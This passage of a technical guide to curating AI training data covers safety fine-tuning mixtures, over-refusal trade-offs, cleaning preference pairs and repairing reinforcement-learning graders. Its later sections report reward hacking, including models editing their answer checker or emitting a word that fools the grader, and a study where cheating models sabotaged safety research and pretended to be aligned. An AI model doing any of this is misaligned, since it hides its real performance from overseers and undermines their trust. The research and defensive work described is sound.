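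Checking and adjusting the mixture seems to have been important. For the jailbreaks, the team also tried generating ten times as many prompts as needed, keeping the 10% that drew the worst answers, and training on corrected answers. The failure rate was still 19% on the validation set and 12.7% on the final test. Training on a public dataset designed to reduce sycophancy made the model more sycophantic.

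A3 did less well on Llama 3.1 8B, which lost general ability easily. Llama's score on a knowledge test fell from 46% to 12% with the settings that had suited Qwen in a simpler baseline. The agent so made ordinary examples 85% of the training mixture, and the sycophancy failure rate fell by only about two percentage points. Zhang and colleagues recommend putting safety examples into the main fine-tuning set rather than training a finished model on them. Anthropic came closer to that advice with Claude Opus 4.8, using its 2,400-example dataset to train a checkpoint from partway through development.

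### Over-refusal

A model trained on too many refusals may start to decline harmless requests, a fault known as over-refusal. If every training example with the word "kill" ends in a refusal, the model may refuse to explain how to kill a frozen computer program. The support assistant could refuse to tell a customer when a prescription will arrive if it is trained on too many refusals about medicines.

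Because most requests are harmless, even a small rise in needless refusals affects many people. Suppose an assistant receives 100,000 requests a day, 100 of them harmful. Fine-tuning on a new dataset cuts the share of harmful requests the assistant answers from 20% to 5%, but raises the share of harmless requests it refuses by two percentage points. The assistant now gives 15 fewer harmful answers a day and refuses about 2,000 more harmless requests. That could be worthwhile if the harmful answers involve weapons, but hardly if they involve mild insults.

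A3's training data includes harmless counterparts to discourage overcorrection. In the sycophancy data, some users wrongly dispute a correct answer and others rightly point out a mistake, so the model can't succeed by always defending its answer. The political data includes plain factual questions that the model should answer without hedging. On the final sycophancy test, the repaired model wrongly resisted the user in 1.1% of the harmless cases.

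No single number of refusals is safe for every dataset. LIMA was trained on only 13 safety examples. It responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent, so it needed more safety examples. A team can add these in small batches, each with harmless requests that use similar words, and measure after every batch how often the model answers harmful requests and refuses harmless ones. It should repeat the safety test even when it adds only ordinary examples, since harmless fine-tuning data can also weaken a model's refusals.

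## Cleaning preference comparisons

A model trained on preference data learns from the difference between two responses, so a pair can be faulty even when both responses are good. The response labelled better may actually be worse, or the two may be nearly equal. The prompt may be too vague for any answer to be right, or the rater may have chosen a response because it was longer or more flattering.

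### How one pair changes a model

Many developers turn preference data into a reward model, a language model trained to give any response a single score r. From two scores it calculates the probability that a person would choose the first response:

P = σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Training lowers −log P for every pair, where P is the probability the model assigns to the recorded label. This raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's, each in proportion to 1 − P, so a pair has the most effect when the model assigns its label a low probability.

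Suppose a customer asks how long refunds take. One reply gives the number of days, and the reward model scores it 2. The other praises the question without answering it, and the model scores it 1.

| Label | P | Effect on the direct reply | Effect on the flattering reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (direct reply won) | 0.73 | Pushed up by 0.27 | Pushed down by 0.27 |
| Reversed (flattering reply won) | 0.27 | Pushed down by 0.73 | Pushed up by 0.73 |

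The reversed label pushes the model in the wrong direction, almost three times as hard as the correct label would push it in the right one. When two responses are nearly tied, P is about 0.5 and the push is 0.5 toward whichever response the annotator happened to choose, so the model learns from an accidental difference.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) applies the same formula without a separate reward model. It scores each response as β log(π/π_ref), where π is the probability that the model being trained assigns to the response, π_ref is the probability before preference training, and β is a constant. A reversed pair therefore makes the model itself more likely to write the worse response.

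Randomly reversed labels do limited damage. If a fraction ε of otherwise identical pairs are mislabelled, training settles where the model gives the better reply a probability P = 1 − ε of being preferred. With 20% mislabelled, the better reply still scores higher, by log 4, or about 1.4. Consistent errors are worse because they don't cancel. If annotators choose the more flattering of two otherwise equal replies 60% of the time, the model learns to give flattery a positive score.

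Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, a report from the developer Skywork AI, that reward models learn such biases. They used RM-Bench, which pairs right and wrong answers written in different styles. One 70-billion-parameter reward model chose correctly 92% of the time when the right answer had the more elaborate style, 80% when the styles matched and 54% when the wrong answer was more elaborate. Another model scored 42% in the last condition, which is worse than guessing.

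### Thirteen cleaning methods compared

*Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) describes PrefCleanBench, the most systematic comparison of cleaning methods. Yeh and Li applied 13 methods to four public datasets. Crowdworkers chose the winners in Anthropic-HH (160,800 training pairs) and HelpSteer2 (8,677), GPT-4 scored the responses in UltraFeedback (54,825), and people and models together labelled PKU-SafeRLHF (72,996). For each cleaned dataset, Yeh and Li fine-tuned Llama3-8B on the winning responses, then trained it on the pairs with DPO.

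The methods find suspect pairs in four ways:

- **A language model as judge.** GPT-4o scores both responses from 1 to 10, and a pair is suspect if the recorded loser scores higher.
- **Reward gap.** Eight models trained on the dataset itself score every pair. The pairs with the smallest average value of r_chosen − r_rejected are suspect.
- **Voting.** Six public reward models each vote on whether the loser deserved to win. One version requires a unanimous vote against the label, the other a majority.
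- **Heuristics.** Two methods tag each prompt by topic and intention, then keep 6,000 prompts with either the most tags or the most varied ones. Three others use instruction-following difficulty (IFD), the ratio of perplexities that some teams use to select fine-tuning examples.

Most of these come in two versions, one that removes the suspect pairs and one that flips their labels. The table gives the mean score that a separate reward model, URM, assigned to the trained models' answers. Scores are comparable only within a column.

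| Method | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.001 | 4.109 | 6.318 | 6.509 |
| GPT-4o judge, remove | 6.113 | 4.189 | 6.928 | 5.657 |
| GPT-4o judge, flip | 5.766 | 3.991 | 5.745 | 5.300 |
| Reward gap, remove | 6.333 | 3.889 | 6.482 | 6.534 |
| Reward gap, flip | 5.248 | 4.114 | 6.125 | 5.207 |
| Unanimous vote, remove | 6.278 | 4.050 | 3.273 | 5.211 |
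| Unanimous vote, flip | 6.842 | 4.020 | 3.201 | 5.371 |
| Majority vote, remove | 7.287 | 4.253 | 8.478 | 6.834 |
| Majority vote, flip | 7.010 | 4.028 | 3.179 | 5.458 |
| Most tags | 6.720 | 4.001 | 7.034 | 6.518 |
| Most varied tags | 6.770 | 3.905 | 7.174 | 6.682 |
| IFD of the winner, remove | 3.972 | 3.843 | 6.244 | 5.826 |
| IFD gap, remove | 5.817 | 3.992 | 7.105 | 6.750 |
| IFD gap, flip | 5.327 | 4.065 | 5.228 | 5.496 |

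Removing the pairs that a majority voted against gave the highest score on all four datasets. No other method beat uncleaned data on every dataset. Only five of the 13 methods beat it on HelpSteer2 and three on UltraFeedback, so a team that picks a cleaning method without testing it has a good chance of making its model worse. On Anthropic-HH, the 6,000 prompts with the most tags, less than 4% of the dataset, gave a better model than the full dataset.

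Flipping usually did worse than removing, and on PKU-SafeRLHF, switching from removing to flipping turned the best result into the worst. To find out why, Yeh and Li read 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the majority rejected and 50 that it kept. Many of the rejected pairs had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions with no product data. Both responses to such a prompt tend to be generic or invented, so neither should be preferred. Flipping also makes correct labels wrong. Because the model was first fine-tuned on the preferred responses, a wrong flip also gave it a worse response to imitate.

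When both responses were harmful, the single judge, GPT-4o, still had to prefer one, so it kept about half of these pairs by chance. Six voters tended to split on them, which made removal more likely.

### How far to trust the benchmark

The comparison favoured the reward-gap and IFD-gap methods, because Yeh and Li tried removing 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the pairs and reported the best outcome for each method. On HelpSteer2, both methods beat no cleaning at their best settings, but with 10% of pairs removed, both did much worse than no cleaning. A team that can train only once can't compare results and then choose a share. Majority voting doesn't require choosing a share, so its lead is more convincing.

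On PKU-SafeRLHF, removing the pairs that all six models reject lowered the score from 6.318 to 3.273, while removing the pairs that a majority reject raised it to 8.478. This is hard to explain, because the majority rule removes every pair that the unanimous rule does, and more. Two other reward models also gave the unanimous version low scores, so the fault is probably in the trained model, not the scoring. DPO may have been unstable on this dataset, and Yeh and Li don't report repeated runs with different random seeds, so the rise to 8.478 also calls for some caution.

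Reward models also did both the cleaning and the judging. URM did not vote, but it may share the voters' preferences. One of the two extra judges, QRM, belongs to the same family as one of the voters. Majority removal beat no cleaning in seven of the extra judges' eight comparisons, all except QRM's on UltraFeedback.

The six voters may not be very independent either. Yeh and Li chose them from the top of the RewardBench leaderboard, where Liu and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 models shared a base model or had very similar training data. When Liu and colleagues tested four of the voters on real human preferences, each agreed with the human choice only 61% to 64% of the time. A majority vote against a label is therefore far from proof that the annotator made a mistake.

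GPT-4o also compared each model's answers to 200 test prompts with those of the model trained on uncleaned data. Ties counted as successes, so even an identical model could score above 50%. On UltraFeedback, every method scored at least 58%, although ten of them had lowered the mean reward.

Majority removal did hold up fairly well in other conditions, raising the mean reward in 26 of 28 tests with seven other training algorithms and in 11 of 16 tests with four other base models. All five failures with other base models were on UltraFeedback or HelpSteer2, and most were small. Running the six voters over the 160,800 Anthropic-HH pairs took less than 24 GPU-hours, or about $60 at the rental price used earlier, compared with about $350 for GPT-4o. At that price, majority removal is worth trying, provided a team also trains a model on the uncleaned pairs for comparison.

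### Human checks before automatic ones

Liu and colleagues started with 40 million public preference pairs and kept 26 million to train their reward models. The first of two stages involved people and covered about a million pairs over eight rounds.

In each round, a language model described the task behind a pair of responses, how objective and controversial the choice was, and what a good response should contain. Annotators corrected these notes and then chose a winner. They had to use a search engine for factual claims and have a model run any code, but they could not leave the judgement to a model. Their labels formed a trusted "gold" set for testing a reward model trained on labels from language models.

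The reward model's mistakes determined which pairs to label next. If the model gave the correct winner of a gold pair a probability P of 0.5 or less, software found up to eight similar pairs in the unlabelled pool. For other gold pairs, it found 8 × (1 − P) similar pairs, rounded up, so a pair with P = 0.7 led to three more. Several language models labelled the new pairs, with similar human-labelled examples in their prompts, and their answers were combined.

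The second stage was automatic. If the best reward model from the first stage agreed with a pair's existing label, the pair kept that label. Otherwise, language models judged the pair, again guided by human examples. In another check, a pair passed if its original label agreed with a second reward model, trained only on human-verified pairs, and with either the language models or the best reward model.

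Liu and colleagues tested how dataset size affects performance, using an early version with 16 million pairs. A model trained with 12 million added uncurated pairs scored no better than one trained on the small starting set alone, whereas adding curated pairs kept raising the score. About 290,000 curated pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

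They also compared ways of curating the first batch. Filtering with language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, and filtering by people raised it by 2.3. The annotators' working conditions mattered as well:

| What annotators had | Gain over the starting model |
|---|---|
| The conversation and two responses | 0.4 points |
| The same, with notes on the task and criteria | 1.1 points |
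| The full procedure, with search and other tools | 3.2 points |

Each condition used a different set of pairs, and the sets differed by up to 0.6 points, so the smallest gain may be chance. The largest gain is well above that, which suggests that some "noisy" human preferences come from people who had no way to check the answers. Better software for finding bad labels would not solve that problem.

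The developer ran these tests on its own product, and the scores measure how well a reward model picks the better response, not how well it trains an assistant. Liu and colleagues themselves warn that higher scores on RewardBench did not reliably mean higher scores on other benchmarks.

Flipping labels helped here, unlike in PrefCleanBench. Adding discarded pairs with their labels reversed raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average from 85.8 to 88.6. The checks behind these flips drew on human-verified examples, so they may have been right more often. Liu and colleagues were also training a reward model, which only ranks responses and doesn't write them. It makes sense to flip a suspect pair's label only when there is strong evidence of a simple mistake, and to remove the pair otherwise.

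### Five open datasets

In November 2025, some of the TuluTalk researchers published a similar study of preference data. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) compared five open DPO datasets by training the same models on each. TuluDPO gave the best average over 14 benchmarks. A dataset made only of programming pairs gave Llama 3.1 8B its best coding scores but lowered its score on a science test from 55% to 45%.

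A reward model then scored every response. In four of the datasets, it agreed with the recorded winner in only 70% to 80% of pairs. Agreement was higher for code, where a missing feature or syntax error is easier to see. Reward models often disagree with people, so the 20% to 30% of pairs where the model disagreed can't all be counted as labelling errors. HelpSteer had further problems, as most of its pairs had nearly equal scores and a language model rated 35% of its prompts average or worse.

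Djuhera and colleagues used these ratings to build a mixture from all five datasets. Their first recipe kept good prompts, dropped pairs whose winner scored below the loser, and kept only higher-scoring winners. This left 170,000 pairs. Llama's average score barely changed (54.2, compared with 54.0 for TuluDPO), and its coding and instruction-following scores fell. Requests for information made up 28.5% of the mixture, compared with 48.6% of TuluDPO by the same count, although the paper elsewhere gives 38% for TuluDPO.

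Restoring 17,000 maths and code pairs raised the average to 55.4. Adding 3,000 pairs for reasoning and information requests, with slightly lower-quality prompts, raised it to 56.0. As with fine-tuning data, filtering on quality alone had removed too many examples of some tasks. The final mixture, UltraMix, is 30% smaller than TuluDPO and beat it on all eight models tested. UltraMix is a filtered blend of five datasets and was compared with each one separately, so some of the gain may come from the blending.

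### Leaving the pairs in and changing the training

A team can also keep doubtful pairs and reduce their effect during training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a corrected loss for a dataset in which a known share ε of the labels is wrong:

L_robust = [(1 − ε) L(chosen, rejected) − ε L(rejected, chosen)] / (1 − 2ε).

The second term subtracts the effect that reversed labels would have on average. With ε at 0.15, the expected loss equals the loss on clean data. This holds only if every pair is equally likely to be reversed. A preference for long answers breaks that assumption, because nearly all the errors then favour the longer answer.

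*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) instead treats each pair as a mixture of correct, reversed and tied. The method compares the pair's current score gap, r_chosen − r_rejected, with the recent average. A gap far above average counts as evidence that the label is right, one far below as evidence that it is reversed, and one close to average as evidence of a tie. Training then reinforces the label, reverses it and keeps the two scores close together, weighting each by the evidence for it. Training starts with ordinary DPO because the early gaps mean little.

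Across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, the resulting models won 60.5% of comparisons with ordinary DPO on average, while the next-best method won 55.5%. The gains were uneven, and a model with 1.5 billion parameters won only 42.5% on one benchmark. The evidence about each label also comes from the model being trained, so a model that has learned to favour flattery would tend to treat labels that reward flattery as correct. Cho and colleagues report that the procedure stayed stable in their tests.

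The "margin" between two responses can mean the difference in their quality scores or in their log-probabilities. *DharmaOCR* (2026), which describes models that read text from images, reports dropping pairs whose quality scores were very close, along with pairs in which both responses were poor. *P²-DPO* (2026) reports removing pairs with extreme margins and keeping the central 95%, but its margin is the difference in log-probability under the original model. That margin shows which response the model was already more likely to produce, and doesn't directly measure which is better.

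### Finding out what annotators rewarded

Like confident learning, these methods tend to miss a bias that runs through the whole dataset. Length is the easiest bias to check. If the longer response wins 70% of the time overall, a curator can check how often it wins among pairs whose content a reader has judged equivalent. If the longer response still usually wins, the curator needs to add pairs in which a short, complete answer beats a padded one.

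For less obvious biases, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, developed a method that doesn't require the curator to guess in advance. It works in three steps:

1. Software computes an embedding of each response and subtracts one from the other. A sparse autoencoder then breaks the difference into 32 features, about four of which are active in any pair.
2. A language model reads pairs in which a feature is strong and describes it in words, such as "uses emojis". A second model checks the description against other pairs.
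3. A logistic regression estimates how much each feature changes the chance of winning, with the difference in length held constant.

The results varied widely between datasets. LMArena is a public site where users vote on anonymous chatbots, and annotators for Community Alignment were told to have conversations about values.

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
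| LMArena | Headings, lists and bold text | +19 points |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 points |
| Anthropic-HH | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 points |
| Anthropic-HH | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 points |
| Community Alignment | Optimistic, with no criticism | +12 points |
| Community Alignment | Stresses sustainability | −34 points |
| Reddit | Gives a definite, unqualified answer | +8 points |

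Several of these preferences would worry a developer who wants an honest assistant. Annotators rewarded confidence and penalised doubt, so the formula gives confident answers higher scores whether or not they are right. Mixing the datasets would not solve these problems. Anthropic-HH penalises compliance with harmful requests while LMArena penalises refusals, so a model trained on both gets contradictory training signals.

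The features correlate with annotators' choices, but may stand in for something else that annotators noticed. The features captured about two-thirds of the predictive signal that a fine-tuned reward model found, so they miss some reasons for those choices. Movva and colleagues compared the features with explanations that annotators had written for their choices. They found that 60% of the explanations matched at least one active feature, compared with 33% for inactive features chosen at random. They excluded questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths problems, so the method is most useful for style and values.

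A curator can act on a feature once it has been named. Movva and colleagues relabelled the LMArena pairs in which users had voted against a response that refused a harmful request. This raised the safety score on a reward benchmark by 37% without reducing overall performance.

### Consensus and minority views

Many of the LMArena users probably did prefer the answer they voted for and had not made a mistake, but the developer overruled them. That may be right for requests that could cause serious harm, but it is a policy decision, and the dataset's documentation should describe it as one.

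The same issue is harder to notice when a filter removes the comparisons most judges reject. Suppose 70% of users want direct medical advice, 30% want the assistant to send them to a doctor, and one randomly chosen user labels each pair. A model trained on all the pairs learns a probability of 0.7 for the direct reply. If six reward models all prefer the direct reply and the team removes every pair whose label they reject, every remaining pair favours direct advice. Training then pushes the probability towards 1, and the model no longer reflects the disagreement among users. Flipping the rejected labels instead of removing the pairs has the same effect.

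Rules based on agreement between annotators can be stricter than they look. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* also suggests dropping pairs with less than 70% agreement. With three annotators, a two-to-one vote is only 67% agreement, so the rule keeps only unanimous pairs. If each annotator independently has an 80% chance of choosing the more popular response, all three agree 52% of the time, and the rule discards almost half the dataset. The discarded pairs are mainly on subjects people disagree about.

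Yeh and Li acknowledge that automatic cleaning may remove minority viewpoints, but their benchmark can't detect this because a mean reward or a single judge's verdict only measures how well the answers score, without showing whose preferences were removed.

A safer approach is to separate questions of fact from questions of taste or values before cleaning. The notes on objectivity and controversy that Liu and colleagues collected could help with this. For a factual question, the team can check the answer and correct the label. Where values differ, it can keep each annotator's vote and identity, and remove only careless or incoherent labels. It can also compare how many pairs it removed from each group of annotators.

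Keeping annotators' identities also lets developers learn each person's preferences. On the Community Alignment dataset, Movva and colleagues used a few examples from each annotator to estimate personal weights for selected features. These weights predicted the annotator's other choices better than one set of weights for everyone. A developer could personalise harmless features, such as the use of paragraphs or bullet points, but not political opinions, so that the assistant doesn't simply repeat each user's views. If a single model serves everyone, someone still has to decide which of two incompatible preferences it should follow.

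## Repairing tasks and graders for reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning the model writes its own answers, so the curator works on the task, the environment (the files, tools and data the model can use) and the grader that scores the result, rather than selecting responses. Suppose the support company trains its assistant to issue refunds in a test copy of its order system. The task is a customer's message, the environment is the order system, and the grader is a program that checks the records for the refund.

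Any of these can be faulty. The order may be missing from the test copy, so nobody could refund it. The grader may reject a correct refund because the assistant entered "20" instead of "20.00". It may also accept an attempt that refunds every order, because it checks only for the expected refund.

### Checking the task and the grader

The quickest check is to run a known correct solution through the grader. If it fails, the task or the grader is broken. Without a reference solution, a curator has to judge whether the task can be done from the information the model gets. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) describes doing this for artificial websites where agents practise. Checking and repair cut the share of tasks wrongly marked as feasible from 12.4% to 2.3%.

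When a grader accepts the reference answer, this shows only that it accepts one correct answer, so the curator should also test it on correct answers written in other ways. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of grader errors. In one study, four configurations of common maths checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewrites that were mathematically identical to the reference answer. In another, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers were correct.

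Testing a grader also requires wrong answers that it should reject, such as an empty reply, a half-finished solution, and the work of a model told to pass without doing the task. Rules that match answers mostly err by rejecting correct answers, while language models used as graders mostly err by accepting wrong ones. On one set of maths problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Small sets of tests for computer programs tend to accept too many wrong programs.

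Graders can also miss damage outside the task, like the extra refunds. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) tests for this by making unrelated changes to the data and checking whether the grader still reports success. A safer refund grader would compare the whole order system before and after the attempt and allow only the expected change. Asking a language model to look for side effects is less reliable. The best judge in one comparison, GPT-5.5, identified the mistake in only 24.1% of 232 runs with harmful side effects.

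### Useful difficulty

Olmo 3's training subtracts the average score of a group of attempts from each attempt's score. The widely used original version of the method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), also divides by the standard deviation:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r).

If two attempts in eight succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each success gets 0.75/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each failure gets −0.25/0.433 ≈ −0.58.

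| Successes in eight attempts | Each success gets | Each failure gets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | |

Tasks solved zero or eight times have no effect, as in Olmo 3's version. Many developers drop them, and some filter more strictly. *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports keeping only tasks with a pass rate between 25% and 75%. This raised a 3-billion-parameter model's average over five maths tests by 4.2%, and training needed less than half as many updates to overtake the unfiltered version. *ReNCE* (2026) reports better results from using only tasks that the model fails at least half the time. It also permanently retires tasks with a pass rate above 80%. Its training method differs from GRPO, so these limits may not suit other projects.

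Filtering out tasks after the model has attempted them wastes the compute used on the discarded attempts. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) proposes predicting each task's pass rate first and generating attempts only for tasks in the middle range.

Eight attempts also measure difficulty poorly. A model with a true success rate of 10% on a task has a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of failing all eight. A task with eight failures is worth setting aside and retrying later, since the model may also improve. If the model never improves on it, someone should check whether the task is broken. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) reports that tasks that seemed unlearnable still gave a usable signal in an average of 2.14 steps per run, compared with 3.13 for learnable tasks, so a total lack of signal couldn't explain why the model made no progress on the seemingly unlearnable ones.

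Difficulty filtering can't distinguish hard tasks from faulty ones. If one of the two successes above was a wrong attempt that the grader passed by mistake, each still gets +1.73, so half of the positive signal reinforces the wrong attempt. With an accurate grader, the correct attempt would have received +2.65 and the wrong one −0.38.

The error does more harm on a task the model can't solve at all. If the grader accepts one wrong attempt in eight, that attempt gets an advantage of +2.65, and all of the positive signal rewards a wrong answer. With correct grading, a filter that drops only tasks whose attempts all score the same would have removed this task. With the error, the task appears hard but solvable, so the filter keeps it. Developers should therefore check graders before measuring difficulty.

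### OpenAI's audits of coding tests

SWE-bench is a family of benchmarks in which a model must repair or extend a real software project and pass hidden tests. In 2024 OpenAI had three experts review each candidate task, which produced a set of 500 tasks called SWE-bench Verified. Two years later, OpenAI found many faults that the reviewers had missed.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. At least 59.4% of the problems had serious faults in the tests or the description. In 35.5%, the tests required specific implementation details, such as a function name that the description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked features that the description left out.

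Models often failed these problems, so 59.4% is not the fault rate for the whole set. But even if the other 362 had no faults, about 16% of SWE-bench Verified would be faulty.

OpenAI then recommended a newer set, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing its 731 public tasks. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 broken (27.4% of the full set), and engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, but the true share could be higher because neither group reviewed the tasks that the filter passed. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of the whole set, estimated that 15% to 24% of the tasks were impossible to solve as stated. Its definition is narrower than OpenAI's,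 which also counts tasks whose tests accept incomplete work.

Both are test sets, so the audits don't measure how often graders fail in training. But the audits show that tests written by professional programmers can be poor graders. The programmers wrote these tests to check one particular change, often after a long discussion that the model never sees. Training tasks taken from project histories have the same problem and may get less review.

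### Audits of training tasks

Audits of training data are rarer. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) examines recorded solutions that developers had used to fine-tune coding models. The developers had kept each solution because it passed its task's tests, so the tests had already acted as a grader.

Rajan ran 873 solutions from the SWE-smith collection alongside the correct fixes, and 19.4% behaved differently from the fix on an input that the task described. Many differences were harmless, such as the order of items in a list, and a language model judged 6.9% of the solutions to be wrong. That share ranges from 6.4% to 10.5%, depending on how two model reviews are combined. In two other collections, 5.4% (R2E-Gym) and 2.3% (NVIDIA's Open-SWE-Traces) were judged wrong, and no person checked any of these verdicts.

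Deliberate attacks find more faults. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes* cites a study in which leading models could cheat on 323 of 1,968 command-line tasks. The number of faults found depends on the attacker as well as the tests. Rajan used Claude models to look for wrong solutions that would pass the tests on 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Claude Sonnet 4 found them for 22.4% of the tasks, and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 for 57.8%. Both models had seen part of the correct fix. Without it, Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on 32%.

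Even an ordinary rate of errors may be worth correcting. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) compares a model trained on a filtered set of command-line tasks with one trained on 3,500 tasks drawn at random from an open collection. The model trained on the random tasks did clearly worse on average. Those tasks included leaked answers, missing checks and wrong reference solutions.

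### Repairing a grader

A language model can write more tests to repair a weak test suite, but the new tests are often faulty. In Rajan's experiment, 61.9% of them rejected the correct fix. Another model then judged whether the remaining tests caught the wrong solutions they were meant to catch. Rajan ran the tests and found that 16 of 42 such verdicts were false.

Running each new test on both the correct solution and the wrong one shows whether it accepts the first and rejects the second, as it must. With this check, Rajan produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong solutions in the SWE-smith data, but these tests cover only the faults that somebody has already found. The maintainers of SWE-Bench Pro repaired or removed 480 tasks in 404 hours of engineering time, about 50 minutes each. Rajan's attacks still succeeded on 23 of 100 tasks sampled from the new version.

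Some developers repeatedly test their own tasks for loopholes. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on Xiaomi's models, describes an agent whose only job is to find ways to cheat. The team closed each loophole and ran the agent again until it found no more. One loophole let the model download a later release of the software it was repairing, which already contained the fix.

The model may still find faults that the attacker missed, so checks should continue during training. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports an audit every one to three days, each covering 10,000 to 100,000 attempts across 147 sets of tasks. Software searches for signs of cheating, such as the model trying to read the grader's files, and for many attempts with exactly the same score, which usually means that a constant answer earns that score. For each set of tasks, the team reconstructs the three best-scoring attempts to see what the model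 actually did. A small team could copy that last step, since it requires reading only a few attempts.

### What models learn from faulty graders

If a grader accepts a share a of wrong answers and rejects a share b of correct ones at random, the average difference in score between a correct and a wrong answer shrinks from 1 to

J = 1 − a − b.

When both shares are 20%, J is 0.6, and the model learns more slowly but in the right direction. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment that reversed the scores on 40% of questions. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still reached 72.0% on a maths test, compared with 75.9% with accurate scoring. However, a Llama model of similar size collapsed when only 30% of scores were reversed.

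Errors that a model can learn to trigger are more dangerous. In another experiment, accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6% when the grader accepted any answer containing a certain word. The model had learned to produce the word instead of solving the problem. This is an example of reward hacking, which means earning a high score by exploiting a fault in the grader or the environment.

Ordinary gaps in a test suite can be much less harmful. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained copies of a small model on the same 250 programming tasks, using either the original tests (about three per task) or about 105 generated ones. The weak tests inflated the training score by 8.37 points, but on new tasks the two versions differed by only 0.20 points. The model had made the same kinds of mistakes before training, and training did not make them more common. The models had at most 1.5 billion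 parameters and trained for 400 steps, so a more capable model in a longer run might learn to exploit the gaps. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes* cites a study in which making half the graders too lenient lowered real ability by 7 points.

Fine-tuning a model before reinforcement learning can make it much more likely to cheat. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models arithmetic puzzles and let them change the program that checked their answers. Only two of eight models learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone. The researchers then fine-tuned the others on 15,599 solutions from a stronger model. Every solution had passed the check, but about 1.2% had done so by cheating. After reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B cheated on 85% to 96% of puzzles, depending on how it generated answers, while Llama 3.1 8B hardly cheated at all. Curators who select fine-tuning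 examples that passed a check should therefore recheck them with a grader that the model that wrote them couldn't change.

Reward hacking can also affect behaviour outside the task. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, November 2025), published by Anthropic, used coding tasks with known weaknesses from the company's real training. The researchers told the model about possible exploits through synthetic documents or hints in its instructions. According to the summary in *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), models that learned to cheat also sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious users and pretended to be aligned. This is a form of emergent misalignment.

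Because the model had information about the exploits beforehand, the experiment shows what can happen once a model cheats, but not how often this happens in ordinary training. At the UK AI Security Institute, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the work with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. According to *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, their models consistently learned to cheat but only sometimes became more broadly misaligned.

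### Fixing the grader or changing the instructions

Anthropic found that it could reduce the wider misalignment by preventing the cheating, adding varied safety training, or telling the model during training that exploiting the grader was acceptable. The last technique is called inoculation prompting. One explanation for why it works is that a model with permission to cheat does not learn to associate cheating with defying its developers.

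Jose and Stastny compared the two approaches directly, using a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests. They ran each version of training five times and averaged ten measures of misalignment.

| Training | Exploits the grader | Wider misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty grader, ordinary instructions | Yes | Clearly higher |
| Faulty grader, cheating described as acceptable | Yes | About the same as in models that never cheated |
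| Repaired grader | No | Low |

Changing the instructions therefore protected the model's wider behaviour, but the model still learned to cheat. A refund assistant trained this way might behave well in conversation and still record refunds that customers never receive. Giving a model permission to cheat can also make it learn the exploits sooner.

The evidence for the technique is mixed. Jose and Stastny note that Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from it, although misalignment was too rare in most of those tests to show a benefit clearly. Jose and Stastny also tried giving the permission in advance, by training the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that present reward hacking as useful to developers. The model then described cheating more favourably, but after reinforcement learning it was more misaligned than models that had not seen the documents.

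Teams should repair the grader first because it is the only one of these measures that also teaches the model to do the task. Changing the instructions is a reasonable precaution against faults that nobody has found, as long as the team tests the finished model without the special instructions.

If the regular grader can't be repaired, a slower, more accurate one can score some of the training steps. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, using an accurate grader every tenth step was enough when the regular grader's fault would only have stalled learning. When the fault would have caused a collapse, the accurate grader had to score every second step, and even then the model kept producing the phrase that fooled the regular grader.

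## Finding the training examples behind an unwanted behaviour

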